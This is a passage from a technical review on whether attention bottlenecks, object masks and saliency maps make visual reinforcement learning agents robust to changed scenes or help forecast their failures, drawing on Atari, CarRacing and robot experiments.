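Their robot experiment shows how much a mask can depend on augmentation. They trained an agent to open a drawer on a surface with a grid pattern, then changed the surface to wood, metal or fabric. With a foreground mask trained only on unaltered images, the agent succeeded 18%, 13% and 38% of the time. When they also altered the backgrounds while training the mask, the agent succeeded 94%, 98% and 99% of the time. The first mask had learned to find the foreground only in the original scene. NetRand's altered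 textures similarly improved AttentionAgent's performance on some new backgrounds.

Augmentation alone also has limits, because it mainly protects an agent from the kinds of change it includes. Wang and colleagues cite results for SAC agents trained with randomised colours, a broader version of colour jitter, which randomly shifts the colours of each training image. On new colours, these agents averaged 464 over nine tasks, while ordinary SAC agents averaged 467. Randomisation raised the score from 414 to 594 in Walker Walk but lowered it from 626 to 465 in Finger Spin.

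Bertoin and colleagues found a similar pattern with the hardest video backgrounds. Two methods that crop or shift the training images averaged 119 and 129, about the same as SAC. SVEA, which blends training images with random photographs, averaged 468. Photographs resemble the test videos much more than shifted images do, so SVEA's agents had in effect trained under conditions similar to the test.

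The saliency-guided agent's further rise to 748 suggests that teaching an agent which pixels matter can add to the benefit of augmentation. It isn't evidence for a bottleneck, because the agent receives the whole image after training. In an ablation, the objective that makes value estimates depend on salient pixels raised SAC's average from 126 to 362 without any altered images. Training the encoder to predict the saliency map from an altered image instead raised it to 375, and using both raised it to 748. Part of the gain reflects better learning in general, as the average score in clean scenes also rose, from 543 to 938.

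Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, again without a bottleneck in the finished agent. They apply the saliency objective to both original and altered images, train the encoder to predict rewards and future features, and penalise the policy if its action probabilities change when the image is altered. They report that this improved on the best earlier methods by an average of 14% with the hardest video backgrounds in DeepMind Control, 39% in the hard setting of a robotics benchmark, and 69% in CARLA, a driving simulator.

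These gains come from a combination of objectives, so the effect of augmentation alone is unclear. Still, they show that an agent can become more robust without limits on which parts of the image reach its policy. The penalty on changed actions applies however a distractor affects behaviour, including through leakage or displaced attention. But it covers only the alterations used in training, so an agent that has learned to ignore photographs in the background might still react to another kind of change.

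## If the mask is right, is the agent robust?

An agent that fails in a changed scene may have selected the wrong part of the image, or selected the right part and acted badly. These errors are hard to separate when the mask is learned, because the agent learns the mask and the policy together. Researchers can separate them by supplying the mask themselves. If the agent still fails with a mask that keeps everything relevant, the problem is in the policy.

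### Four masks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested such a mask on Atari games. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), uses an object detector to draw a box around each object and blanks everything outside the boxes. A standard convolutional network, trained with PPO, then receives the last four masked frames. This is hard attention, like AttentionAgent's patch selection, but training has no influence on what passes. The four versions of the mask differ in what they keep inside the boxes:

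- Object masks keep each object's full appearance, in shades of grey.
- Binary masks fill every box with white, so only the positions and sizes of the boxes remain.
- Class masks fill each box with a shade that stands for the type of object.
- Planes give each type of object its own black-and-white image.

For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on ordinary greyscale frames and others on a list of object properties, such as position and size, with no image. For each type of input and each of 12 games, they trained three agents for 40 million frames and had each agent play 10 episodes. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the 30 episode scores.

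The boxes come from OCAtari, which can read object positions from the game's memory. This makes them much more reliable than a typical detector's output, though Blüml and colleagues note that the masks can be wrong for small objects in Ms. Pacman.

### Reward in the original games

Masking cost little reward in most of the unmodified games. The table shows the six games with the largest differences.

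| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 912 | 802 | 988 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 |
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 |
| Bank Heist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,274 |

In Ms. Pacman, object masks raised the score by 85% even though they hide the walls of the maze. The agents never got past the first maze in training, so they could learn where its walls were without seeing them. The clearest loss was in Bank Heist, where object masks lowered the score by 26% while the other masks raised it.

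Some of these differences depend on how the researchers ran the test. In training, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice, a standard way to add randomness. The main tests left this out. When the researchers put it back, object masks still scored higher than pixels in Ms. Pacman (5,195 to 3,173) but now scored lower in Space Invaders (688 to 745).

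### New colours and shapes

The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on altered games from HackAtari, which changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory. Some of the changes affect only how objects look. Each cell shows the score before and after the change.

| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: new colours for both boxers | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
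| Breakout: redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 |
| Amidar: player drawn as a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 |

Binary masks protected the agent almost completely, but object masks protected it only partly. In the game Freeway, the agent's performance dropped as much with object masks as with no mask. Both kinds of mask select the same places, so binary masks protect better because they discard the objects' appearance. This supports the suspicion that AttentionAgent tolerated new colours partly because its controller receives no colour information.

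The protection also depends on the detector. A tool that reads positions from memory will find a black car as easily as a yellow one, but a detector that works from pixels might miss the black one. Sorting objects into types adds another way to fail. When the researchers redrew Amidar's enemies as pigs, the score of the agent with planes fell from 526 to 108, possibly because the pigs appeared in a plane that had been empty during training. The change hardly affected the pixel agent, which scored 555.

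### Following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, a policy can misuse objects that the mask correctly keeps. The agent plays a built-in opponent until one of them has 21 points, so the result ranges from −21 to 21. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can learn to return the ball by following the opponent.

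Researchers have noticed this shortcut more than once. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes an agent trained on a custom version of Pong against an opponent that always tracked the ball. The agent did no better than random play against an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an Atari agent that easily beat the usual opponent but couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

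HackAtari's "lazy" opponent makes the shortcut unreliable. As Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the suite monitors the ball's horizontal speed in the game's memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the suite resets the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. The objects look the same and the agent's task is no harder, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is. The table gives the OCCAM agents' scores, including those from a test with randomly repeated actions.

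| Input | Usual opponent | Lazy | Lazy, repeated actions | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | −7.1 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 12.1 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 16.9 | 21 |
| Object list | 21 | −21 | −19.3 | −20.9 |

The agent with the object list is the clearest case of a policy error. Its input contained no background, yet it lost every point against the lazy opponent and nearly every point when it couldn't see the opponent. It had evidently learned to rely on the wrong object, the opponent. A correct mask would not have removed the opponent, because a good player needs to know where it is to aim past it.

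The masked agents did much better, which is harder to explain, since the opponent's paddle is as visible in the masked frames as in the original ones. Blüml and colleagues suggest that agents learn whichever cue is easiest to extract. They think masking, combined with a convolutional network's focus on nearby pixels, favours the ball because the ball bounces off the agent's own paddle. But the pixel agent also has a convolutional network, so the mask must make the difference. The ball may stand out better against black. Painting Pong's background black, without detecting any objects, would test this.

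The score of 20 for object masks probably overstates their advantage. It fell to 12 with repeated actions, and *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper on the same method by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, reports 8.6. Binary masks averaged 11, with a 95% interval from −2 to 20. The scores may have varied so widely because the three agents had learned to rely on different cues. These agents scored 21 with the opponent hidden, so they could play without that cue, but their scores still fell when it was misleading.

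An agent can also avoid the trap without a mask. One that saw ordinary frames scored 18 against the lazy opponent after training with C51, which estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of their average. But with repeated actions, it scored only 1.3.

### When the rules get easier

Masks helped even less with other changes to how objects behave. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still at the edge of the screen, so the chicken can walk straight across. The agents with object and binary masks scored 33 in ordinary traffic but 0 in this version. The pixel agent scored 7, and the C51 agent, which also has no mask, scored 33. The detector still found every car, so the masked agents' failure must come from the policy. They may have learned to move in response to particular traffic patterns, which never appeared in this version.

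Failure in an altered game could also mean that the game has become harder. To check this, the HackAtari study by Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 non-professional players. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People did better in the altered version of 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pacman. The study also tested several agents that work with objects, including OCCAM. They coped well with new colours, but most gameplay changes caused large drops in performance.

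The altered version of Ms. Pacman has a new maze. None of the OCCAM agents kept even a fifth of its score in any of the three new mazes tested. The masked agents couldn't see the new walls. The pixel agent could, but it kept only 3% to 18% of its score. Seeing the walls is evidently not enough for an agent that has trained in only one maze.

### The missing riverbanks

In Riverraid, the problem is the mask itself. The player flies a jet along a river and must avoid crashing into the banks, but all four masks remove the banks because the detector doesn't treat them as objects.

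| Version of Riverraid | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 |
| New colours (set 2) | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 8,164 | 7,995 |
| Straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,833 | 2,932 |

The masked agents did as well as the pixel agent on the original river because, as Blüml and colleagues point out, an agent can learn the river's course by playing. The network has no memory beyond four frames, so it probably recognised each stretch of river from the enemies and other objects in view. When the researchers replaced the river with a straight channel of constant width, what the agents had learned about the banks was wrong, and they could not see the new ones. The 95% interval for binary masks is only 2,690 to 2,724, which suggests these agents tended to crash at about the same point.

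A pixel agent trained with DQN, the standard Q-network, scored 13,066 on the straight river and 8,987 on the original, so the straight river isn't harder for an agent that can see it. The masked agents therefore seem to have failed because their mask left out the banks. Training hid this error because the banks, though they always mattered, never moved, and the agents could do without seeing them. Adding the banks to the mask and retraining would show whether their absence explains the whole drop.

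The pixel agent, by contrast, handled the straight river but kept only 5% of its score when the colours changed. Masks would therefore look better than pixels if a researcher tested only new colours, but worse if the only test were the straight river.

### Segments instead of supplied objects

Outside of games, an agent can't read object positions from memory. The single-region agent built by Pinto and Tavares instead finds its regions, or proto-objects, in the pixels. It adjusts the frame's colours with a few trainable weights, then reduces each of the three colour channels to on or off, which leaves at most eight colours. Each connected area of one colour becomes a segment, described by 11 numbers, including its colour, centre and area. The agent then ranks these segments much as AttentionAgent ranks patches, but a CarRacing frame has only about 13 segments, compared with 529 patches.

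This agent has 38% as many weights as AttentionAgent. It scored slightly higher than the retrained AttentionAgent in CarRacing (910 to 889) and about the same in DoomTakeCover (931 to 959). A larger version, which has 2,671 weights and selects ten segments, scored 1,193 in DoomTakeCover. The scores are averages over 400 test episodes, not over repeated training runs.

None of these tests changed the environment, but the design suggests that a change of colour would have either no effect or a drastic one. Slightly darker grass leaves every channel on the same side of its threshold, so the segments stay the same. A larger shift could merge the grass with the road. Early in training, the agent merged the dark road with the black instrument panel below it, but this did little harm because the agent steered by the smaller area of grass, which usually lies in the direction of the next turn. Losing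 the boundary between grass and road would be more serious.

### What correct selection leaves to the policy

Selecting the right objects protects an agent from changes outside them, and discarding their appearance also protects it from new colours. But the policy still has to learn how the objects' positions and movements relate to each other, and it can learn this in a way that works only in the training game. In the shorter paper by Blüml and colleagues, the mask clearly didn't help when the two boxers in Boxing swapped starting positions. The agent with object masks fell from 93 to −6, while the pixel agent fell only from 91 to 57, though scores varied enormously between episodes.

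*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026), by a team that overlaps with OCCAM's, traces part of this weakness to how agents receive positions. The team read objects from the game's memory and gave agents either each object's screen position or its position relative to a reference object, usually the player's character. If the player is at (40, 100) and a target is at (60, 110), the target's relative position is (20, 10), and it stays the same when both move 8 pixels to the right. An agent given screen positions has to learn the right response again for each part of the screen.

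The study trained two types of agent, five of each per game, and measured how much of their score the agents lost in altered games. One type used a simple fully connected network, and the other used a transformer, which combines information about the objects through self-attention.

| Agent | Loss in HackAtari games | Loss when the whole picture shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 62% | 44% |
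| Simple network, relative positions | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | 1% |

In the HackAtari games, agents that received perfect information about objects, with their positions on the screen, lost far more performance than the agent that received raw pixels. Using relative positions instead removed most of that loss, although the agent received the same objects. The pixel agent lost 7%, much less than in many of the OCCAM tests, partly because the HackAtari figures are also interquartile means, which leave out the worst failures.

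Relative positions still leave a selection problem, because someone has to choose the reference object. In a simple game of tag, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times per episode when positions were relative to the player, compared with 1.8 times with screen positions. After training with five distractors, it did equally well with zero to ten. When the researchers used a distractor as the reference object, the transformer made only 0.7 catches per episode. They chose the reference by hand in every game and acknowledge that they assumed a perfect object detector.

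## Do attention maps show in advance where an agent will fail?

A sensible attention map doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with a changed scene, because a policy can fail even when its mask keeps all the right objects. The map might still help researchers predict failures, for example by showing that an agent relies on something likely to change.

In Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues noticed a pattern in their agent's maps that they call trip wires. The agent attends to a spot on each side of its ship, and when a bullet crosses one of the spots, it moves the other way. The same map could support three different claims:

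- *Availability:* the content of these two spots reached the policy.
- *Explanation:* the agent moved because a bullet crossed one of the spots.
- *Forecast:* the agent will fail to dodge bullets fast enough to jump past the spots between frames.

The claim about what information is available to the agent follows largely from how the agent is built. To support the explanation of the agent's behavior, researchers would have to change what happens at the spots the attention map highlights and see whether the agent still moves. Only a test with faster bullets could confirm the forecast.

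### What the checks on the maps support

In 2019, Mott and colleagues tested whether their attention maps show what the agent uses. When they removed every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one, the agents kept most of their score, so the agents evidently didn't need the faintly attended locations. Mott and colleagues didn't report the opposite test, removing only the strongly attended locations, which would show whether the agents needed those.

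They also compared the attention maps with saliency maps, using the blurring method that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. In the version used by Mott and colleagues, the saliency of a point (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(X′ᵢⱼ) − π(X)‖²,

where π(X) is the list of action probabilities for the original frame and π(X′ᵢⱼ) is the list after blurring around that point. If blurring the ball changes the probabilities of moving left and right from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the saliency there is ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09.

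Mott and colleagues let a trained agent play for over 200 frames, then repeatedly fed it the last frame, blurred in a different place each time. In their example from Ms. Pacman, the agent's choice of action depended mostly on the area around the player, which matched the attention map of one query. They report that the maps made by blurring corresponded well to the attention maps, but give no numerical measure of the agreement.

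The blur test can detect reliance on content outside the attended area that the cut-off test misses. The agent's features mix in content from neighbouring parts of the image before attention weights them, so removing low weights doesn't remove that content. Blurring alters the pixels themselves, so if the policy had relied heavily on content outside the attended area, its output should have changed. But each blur affected only one frame, so the test doesn't account for information that the agent's memory had already carried across the screen.

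The checks suggest that the maps are a fair guide to what information the agent uses in familiar frames, but they give less support to explanations of why the agent uses it. In Ms. Pacman, Mott and colleagues saw the agent's attention scan possible paths ahead of the player and described this as forward planning. In the blur test, however, the query that looked furthest ahead matched the saliency map for the agent's value estimate, which is its prediction of future reward. This type of agent uses the value estimate to learn, but not to choose actions once it is trained. The agent may therefore scan distant paths mainly to predict its score, and the attention map would look the same if it were planning.

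The checks do not directly show that attention maps can predict failure, because the attention weights may change when the scene does. The patches AttentionAgent selected on the ordinary CarRacing track looked sensible, and nothing about them suggested that it would select random noise instead of the road.

A built-in attention map can help predict failures because it shows when an agent is attending to an empty patch of screen that a bullet might later enter. A saliency map made by blurring parts of the screen doesn't reveal this "trip wire" until a bullet arrives, since blurring an empty patch changes nothing. Researchers can therefore use the attention map to choose where to test the agent.

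### Warnings from agents with no bottleneck

The clearest measured link between attention and failure comes from ordinary convolutional agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents with no built-in attention, whose "attention" the researchers calculated mainly by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides a network's output among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats the process back to the pixels. Because the total stays the same at every layer, the researchers could add up the shares of all the pixels in an object. They averaged these sums over 50 fixed frames to give each agent an attention profile with a share for each object, such as 60% for the bricks in Breakout.

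They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, using the same network architecture throughout. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. DQN and QR-DQN estimate the value of each action and learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks in Breakout and measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (changed − original) / original,

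which is −1 if the agent loses everything and 0 if it loses nothing. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels. The figures are approximate.

| Algorithm | Original score | Attention to bricks | Δr, new brick colour | Δr, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 400 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | −1 | 0 |
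| DQN | 200 | 60% | −1 | 0 |

QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the ordinary game, but its attention profile differed from theirs. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to expect its collapse.

The four algorithms differ in many ways, and one of these differences could have caused both the attention to the bricks and the collapse. The researchers therefore varied the replay buffer's size in DQN and QR-DQN, from 100 stored experiences to a million, with three agents per setting. Larger buffers raised the attention to the bricks from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with the new colours. The effect on robustness was weaker in QR-DQN, so the buffer can't be the only cause.

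This evidence still does not show that a profile can predict how well an individual agent will cope. The study reports no correlation between each agent's attention to the bricks and its loss of reward. In the main experiment, a researcher could have predicted the losses about as well from each agent's training algorithm alone as from the profiles. The profiles differed between algorithms in all four games studied (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman), but the researchers tested agents with changed colours only in Breakout.

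The percentages also depend on how researchers calculate them. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN attended strongly to the bricks, but one of them, SmoothGrad, gave the bricks a larger share in A2C and PPO as well. In a custom version of Pong, all three assigned more than 60% of the total to the background. A rule such as "agents with over half their attention on the bricks will fail" would therefore not hold across methods. Object size also affects the percentages. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, it received a larger share even in untrained networks, which couldn't yet have learned to rely on it.

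The custom Pong experiments linked attention to preferences rather than to failure. The researchers trained A2C agents on three versions of the game: one with a single ball, one with a second ball that earned nothing, and one in which the agent also earned a point each time it hit the second ball. In the last version, the agents shifted their attention to the second ball. The researchers then ran 100 trials per agent in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that received more attention, even when the balls' colours were swapped. This shows that the attention profiles reflect something about behaviour, but the agents had already trained with the balls they were choosing between, so the trials didn't test an unfamiliar situation.

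Another experiment came close to forecasting a failure. Agents controlled a simulated arm that had to press one of four coloured buttons, and their attention profiles showed more reliance on the arm's sense of its own position than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had learned where the buttons were and no longer needed to see them. Ten new agents, trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random, attended to the buttons significantly more. The researchers don't report moving the buttons for the original agents, which would have tested their suspicion directly, but they name predicting robustness as a possible future use of attention profiles.

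Even with these limits, the Breakout result weakens the case for using a bottleneck to warn of failures, because outside analysis found a vulnerability in agents that were not designed to be interpretable.

### Plausible stories and the tests they need

When an attention map looks sensible, it is easy to invent an explanation and leave it untested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency or attention maps. Forty of the claims proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Nine of the 46 relied on built-in attention maps, and none of the nine came with a test. These included claims by Mott and colleagues about trip wires and path scanning. Mott and colleagues did intervene in Seaquest by pasting in a fish, but that tested a different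 claim.

Atrey and colleagues then used three existing saliency methods to form explanations of how convolutional A2C agents play Atari games. They tested three of these explanations in versions of the games where they could change the game itself as well as its pixels.

In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight a tunnel the agent has made through the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it is moved sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the tunnel was moved left and strengthened when it was moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlight seems to have depended on the tunnel's location as much as on its being a tunnel.

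In the maze game Amidar, viewers thought enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between salience and distance, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their salience. The viewers had apparently seen the pattern because they expected it.

The third test is the most relevant to forecasting. The score display in Amidar was often as salient as the player's character, so Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed number at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes lowered the reward to some degree, typically because the agent died early, so the map had correctly highlighted something the agent depended on. But the display's saliency stayed much the same however badly the agent played. With one type of saliency map, the correlation between the change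 in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.27, so saliency accounted for less than 8% of the variation in lost reward. The map could help a researcher decide what to change, but not predict which change would reduce the reward most.

A forecast of failure can also be right for the wrong reason. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. The saliency map showed that while lining up this shot, the agent depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They inferred that it had learned a precise series of moves and wasn't robust. Other Pong agents did fail in later tests with the "lazy" opponent, but they seem to have done so because they followed the opponent's paddle, not because they had memorised moves.

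In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, importance maps did not reveal that convolutional Pong agents had learned a shortcut, which was to follow the opponent's paddle. The maps suggested that the agents had good reasons for their actions, yet the agents failed once the opponent was hidden. A map can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not whether the agent aims past it or follows it. The researchers found the shortcut with a different design, which turns the policy into a decision tree over named quantities, such as the distance between the two paddles. A person reading the tree can see that quantity and remove it.

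Maps are more useful when the agent relies on something it shouldn't be using. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the top of Atari frames to encode the best move according to an expert agent, then trained agents that could exploit these hints. They report that saliency maps helped non-experts detect agents that were succeeding for the wrong reasons. The fault was artificial, though, and in an obvious place. When an agent uses the right object in the wrong way, the map may look normal.

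Papers still draw untested conclusions from attention maps. *WorldGuide* (2026), a paper on robot control, presents maps with little attention on wall tiles, countertops and distant clutter, and cites them as evidence of "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". The maps alone can't establish that, because a new distractor might attract attention even if the familiar background did not.

### What a bottleneck adds to these tests

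People can still invent explanations for the behavior of an agent with an attention bottleneck, but the bottleneck gives them a specific component to test. A saliency map of an agent without a bottleneck measures the whole network and doesn't correspond to any single part of it. The agent uses the weights in a built-in attention map in its calculations, so researchers can edit them and see what happens.

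Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each explanation in a form that an experiment could refute, specifying which objects are salient, what this implies the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. The trip-wire story fits this form well. Bullets near the ship receive attention, so the agent has learned to detect them crossing the wire, which makes it dodge. A researcher could test this by setting the weights around the left-hand wire to zero whenever a bullet approaches it. If the agent dodged anyway, the story would be wrong or incomplete.

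AttentionAgent allows a cleaner test because its controller receives only coordinates. Researchers could record these coordinates on an ordinary track, then feed them to the controller while the selection step receives a recoloured image of the same track. If the car drove normally with the recorded coordinates but crashed with those selected from the recoloured image, the fault would lie in the selection. No comparable test can separate selection from control as completely in an agent whose policy receives all the features.

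Memory complicates these tests. Atrey and colleagues caution that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with recurrent networks, which both the query-based attention agent and AttentionAgent use. An agent might dodge because it saw the bullet several steps earlier, so researchers would need to edit the weights from the moment the bullet appeared.

Even a built-in attention map can be hard to interpret when an important cue seems to be missing from it. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes a driving network that passes road-scene information through an attention module. When the researchers removed parts of the scene, the network's attention often moved to other relevant cues. In some failure cases, though, it appeared to give important cues too little attention, and the paper leaves open whether the map explains those failures correctly. Removing a cue that received little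 attention would help settle this, because if the car then drove differently, the network must have used the cue despite its low weight.

### What a forecasting study would need

No published study seems to have tested whether the built-in attention maps of reinforcement learning agents predict their failures in changed scenes. Work on self-driving cars partly shows how this could be tested. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict a driving network's steering error from its saliency maps. ThirdEye, a system described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), converts saliency maps into a score and flags a scene as suspicious when the score passes a threshold.

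Both methods use the map of the current scene, so they could raise an alarm during a drive but not before it. According to the 2024 paper, computing saliency maps while the car is moving takes considerable processing. An agent with an attention bottleneck would avoid most of this processing, because it computes its map anyway.

Alarms like these can look much better in hindsight than they would in use. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied a robot policy whose success rate fell from 57% to 17% when something blocked part of its view. They trained a simple detector on the policy's internal activations, not its attention, to recognise the steps before a failure. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a step shortly before failure a higher warning score than another step, was 0.972, where guessing would score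 0.5. On failures caused by a shaking camera, which the detector hadn't trained on, it scored 0.689. It also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode under normal conditions. Mahato and Ren add that they trained and tested the detector on the same tasks and starting positions, so their results don't show that it could predict failures in new episodes.

A study of whether attention maps predict failure would have to avoid the same problems. Researchers would record maps only in the original environment and write down their predictions before running any changed version. They might predict that agents with more attention weight on the enemies will lose more reward when the enemies change colour. They would then test the predictions on agents not used to develop the method, with enough training runs of one algorithm to compare individual agents.

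The study would also need to compare the attention map with other predictors, including the agent's original score and a saliency profile of an unconstrained agent with the same encoder and training. A built-in map is useful for this purpose only if it predicts failures better than outside analysis does. For AttentionAgent, the gap in votes between the tenth and eleventh patches may be a better predictor than the map itself. The map shows which ten patches received the most votes but not by how much, and an agent with a small gap is more likely to select different patches when the colours change.

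Some of the changes should alter how objects behave, such as the lazy opponent in Pong, because a method that predicts only the effects of new colours would miss many of the failures in earlier tests. Many others should be harmless, to reveal false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 changes break an agent, and a method flags nine of them but also 20% of the harmless ones. It would produce 27 warnings, of which 18 would be false.
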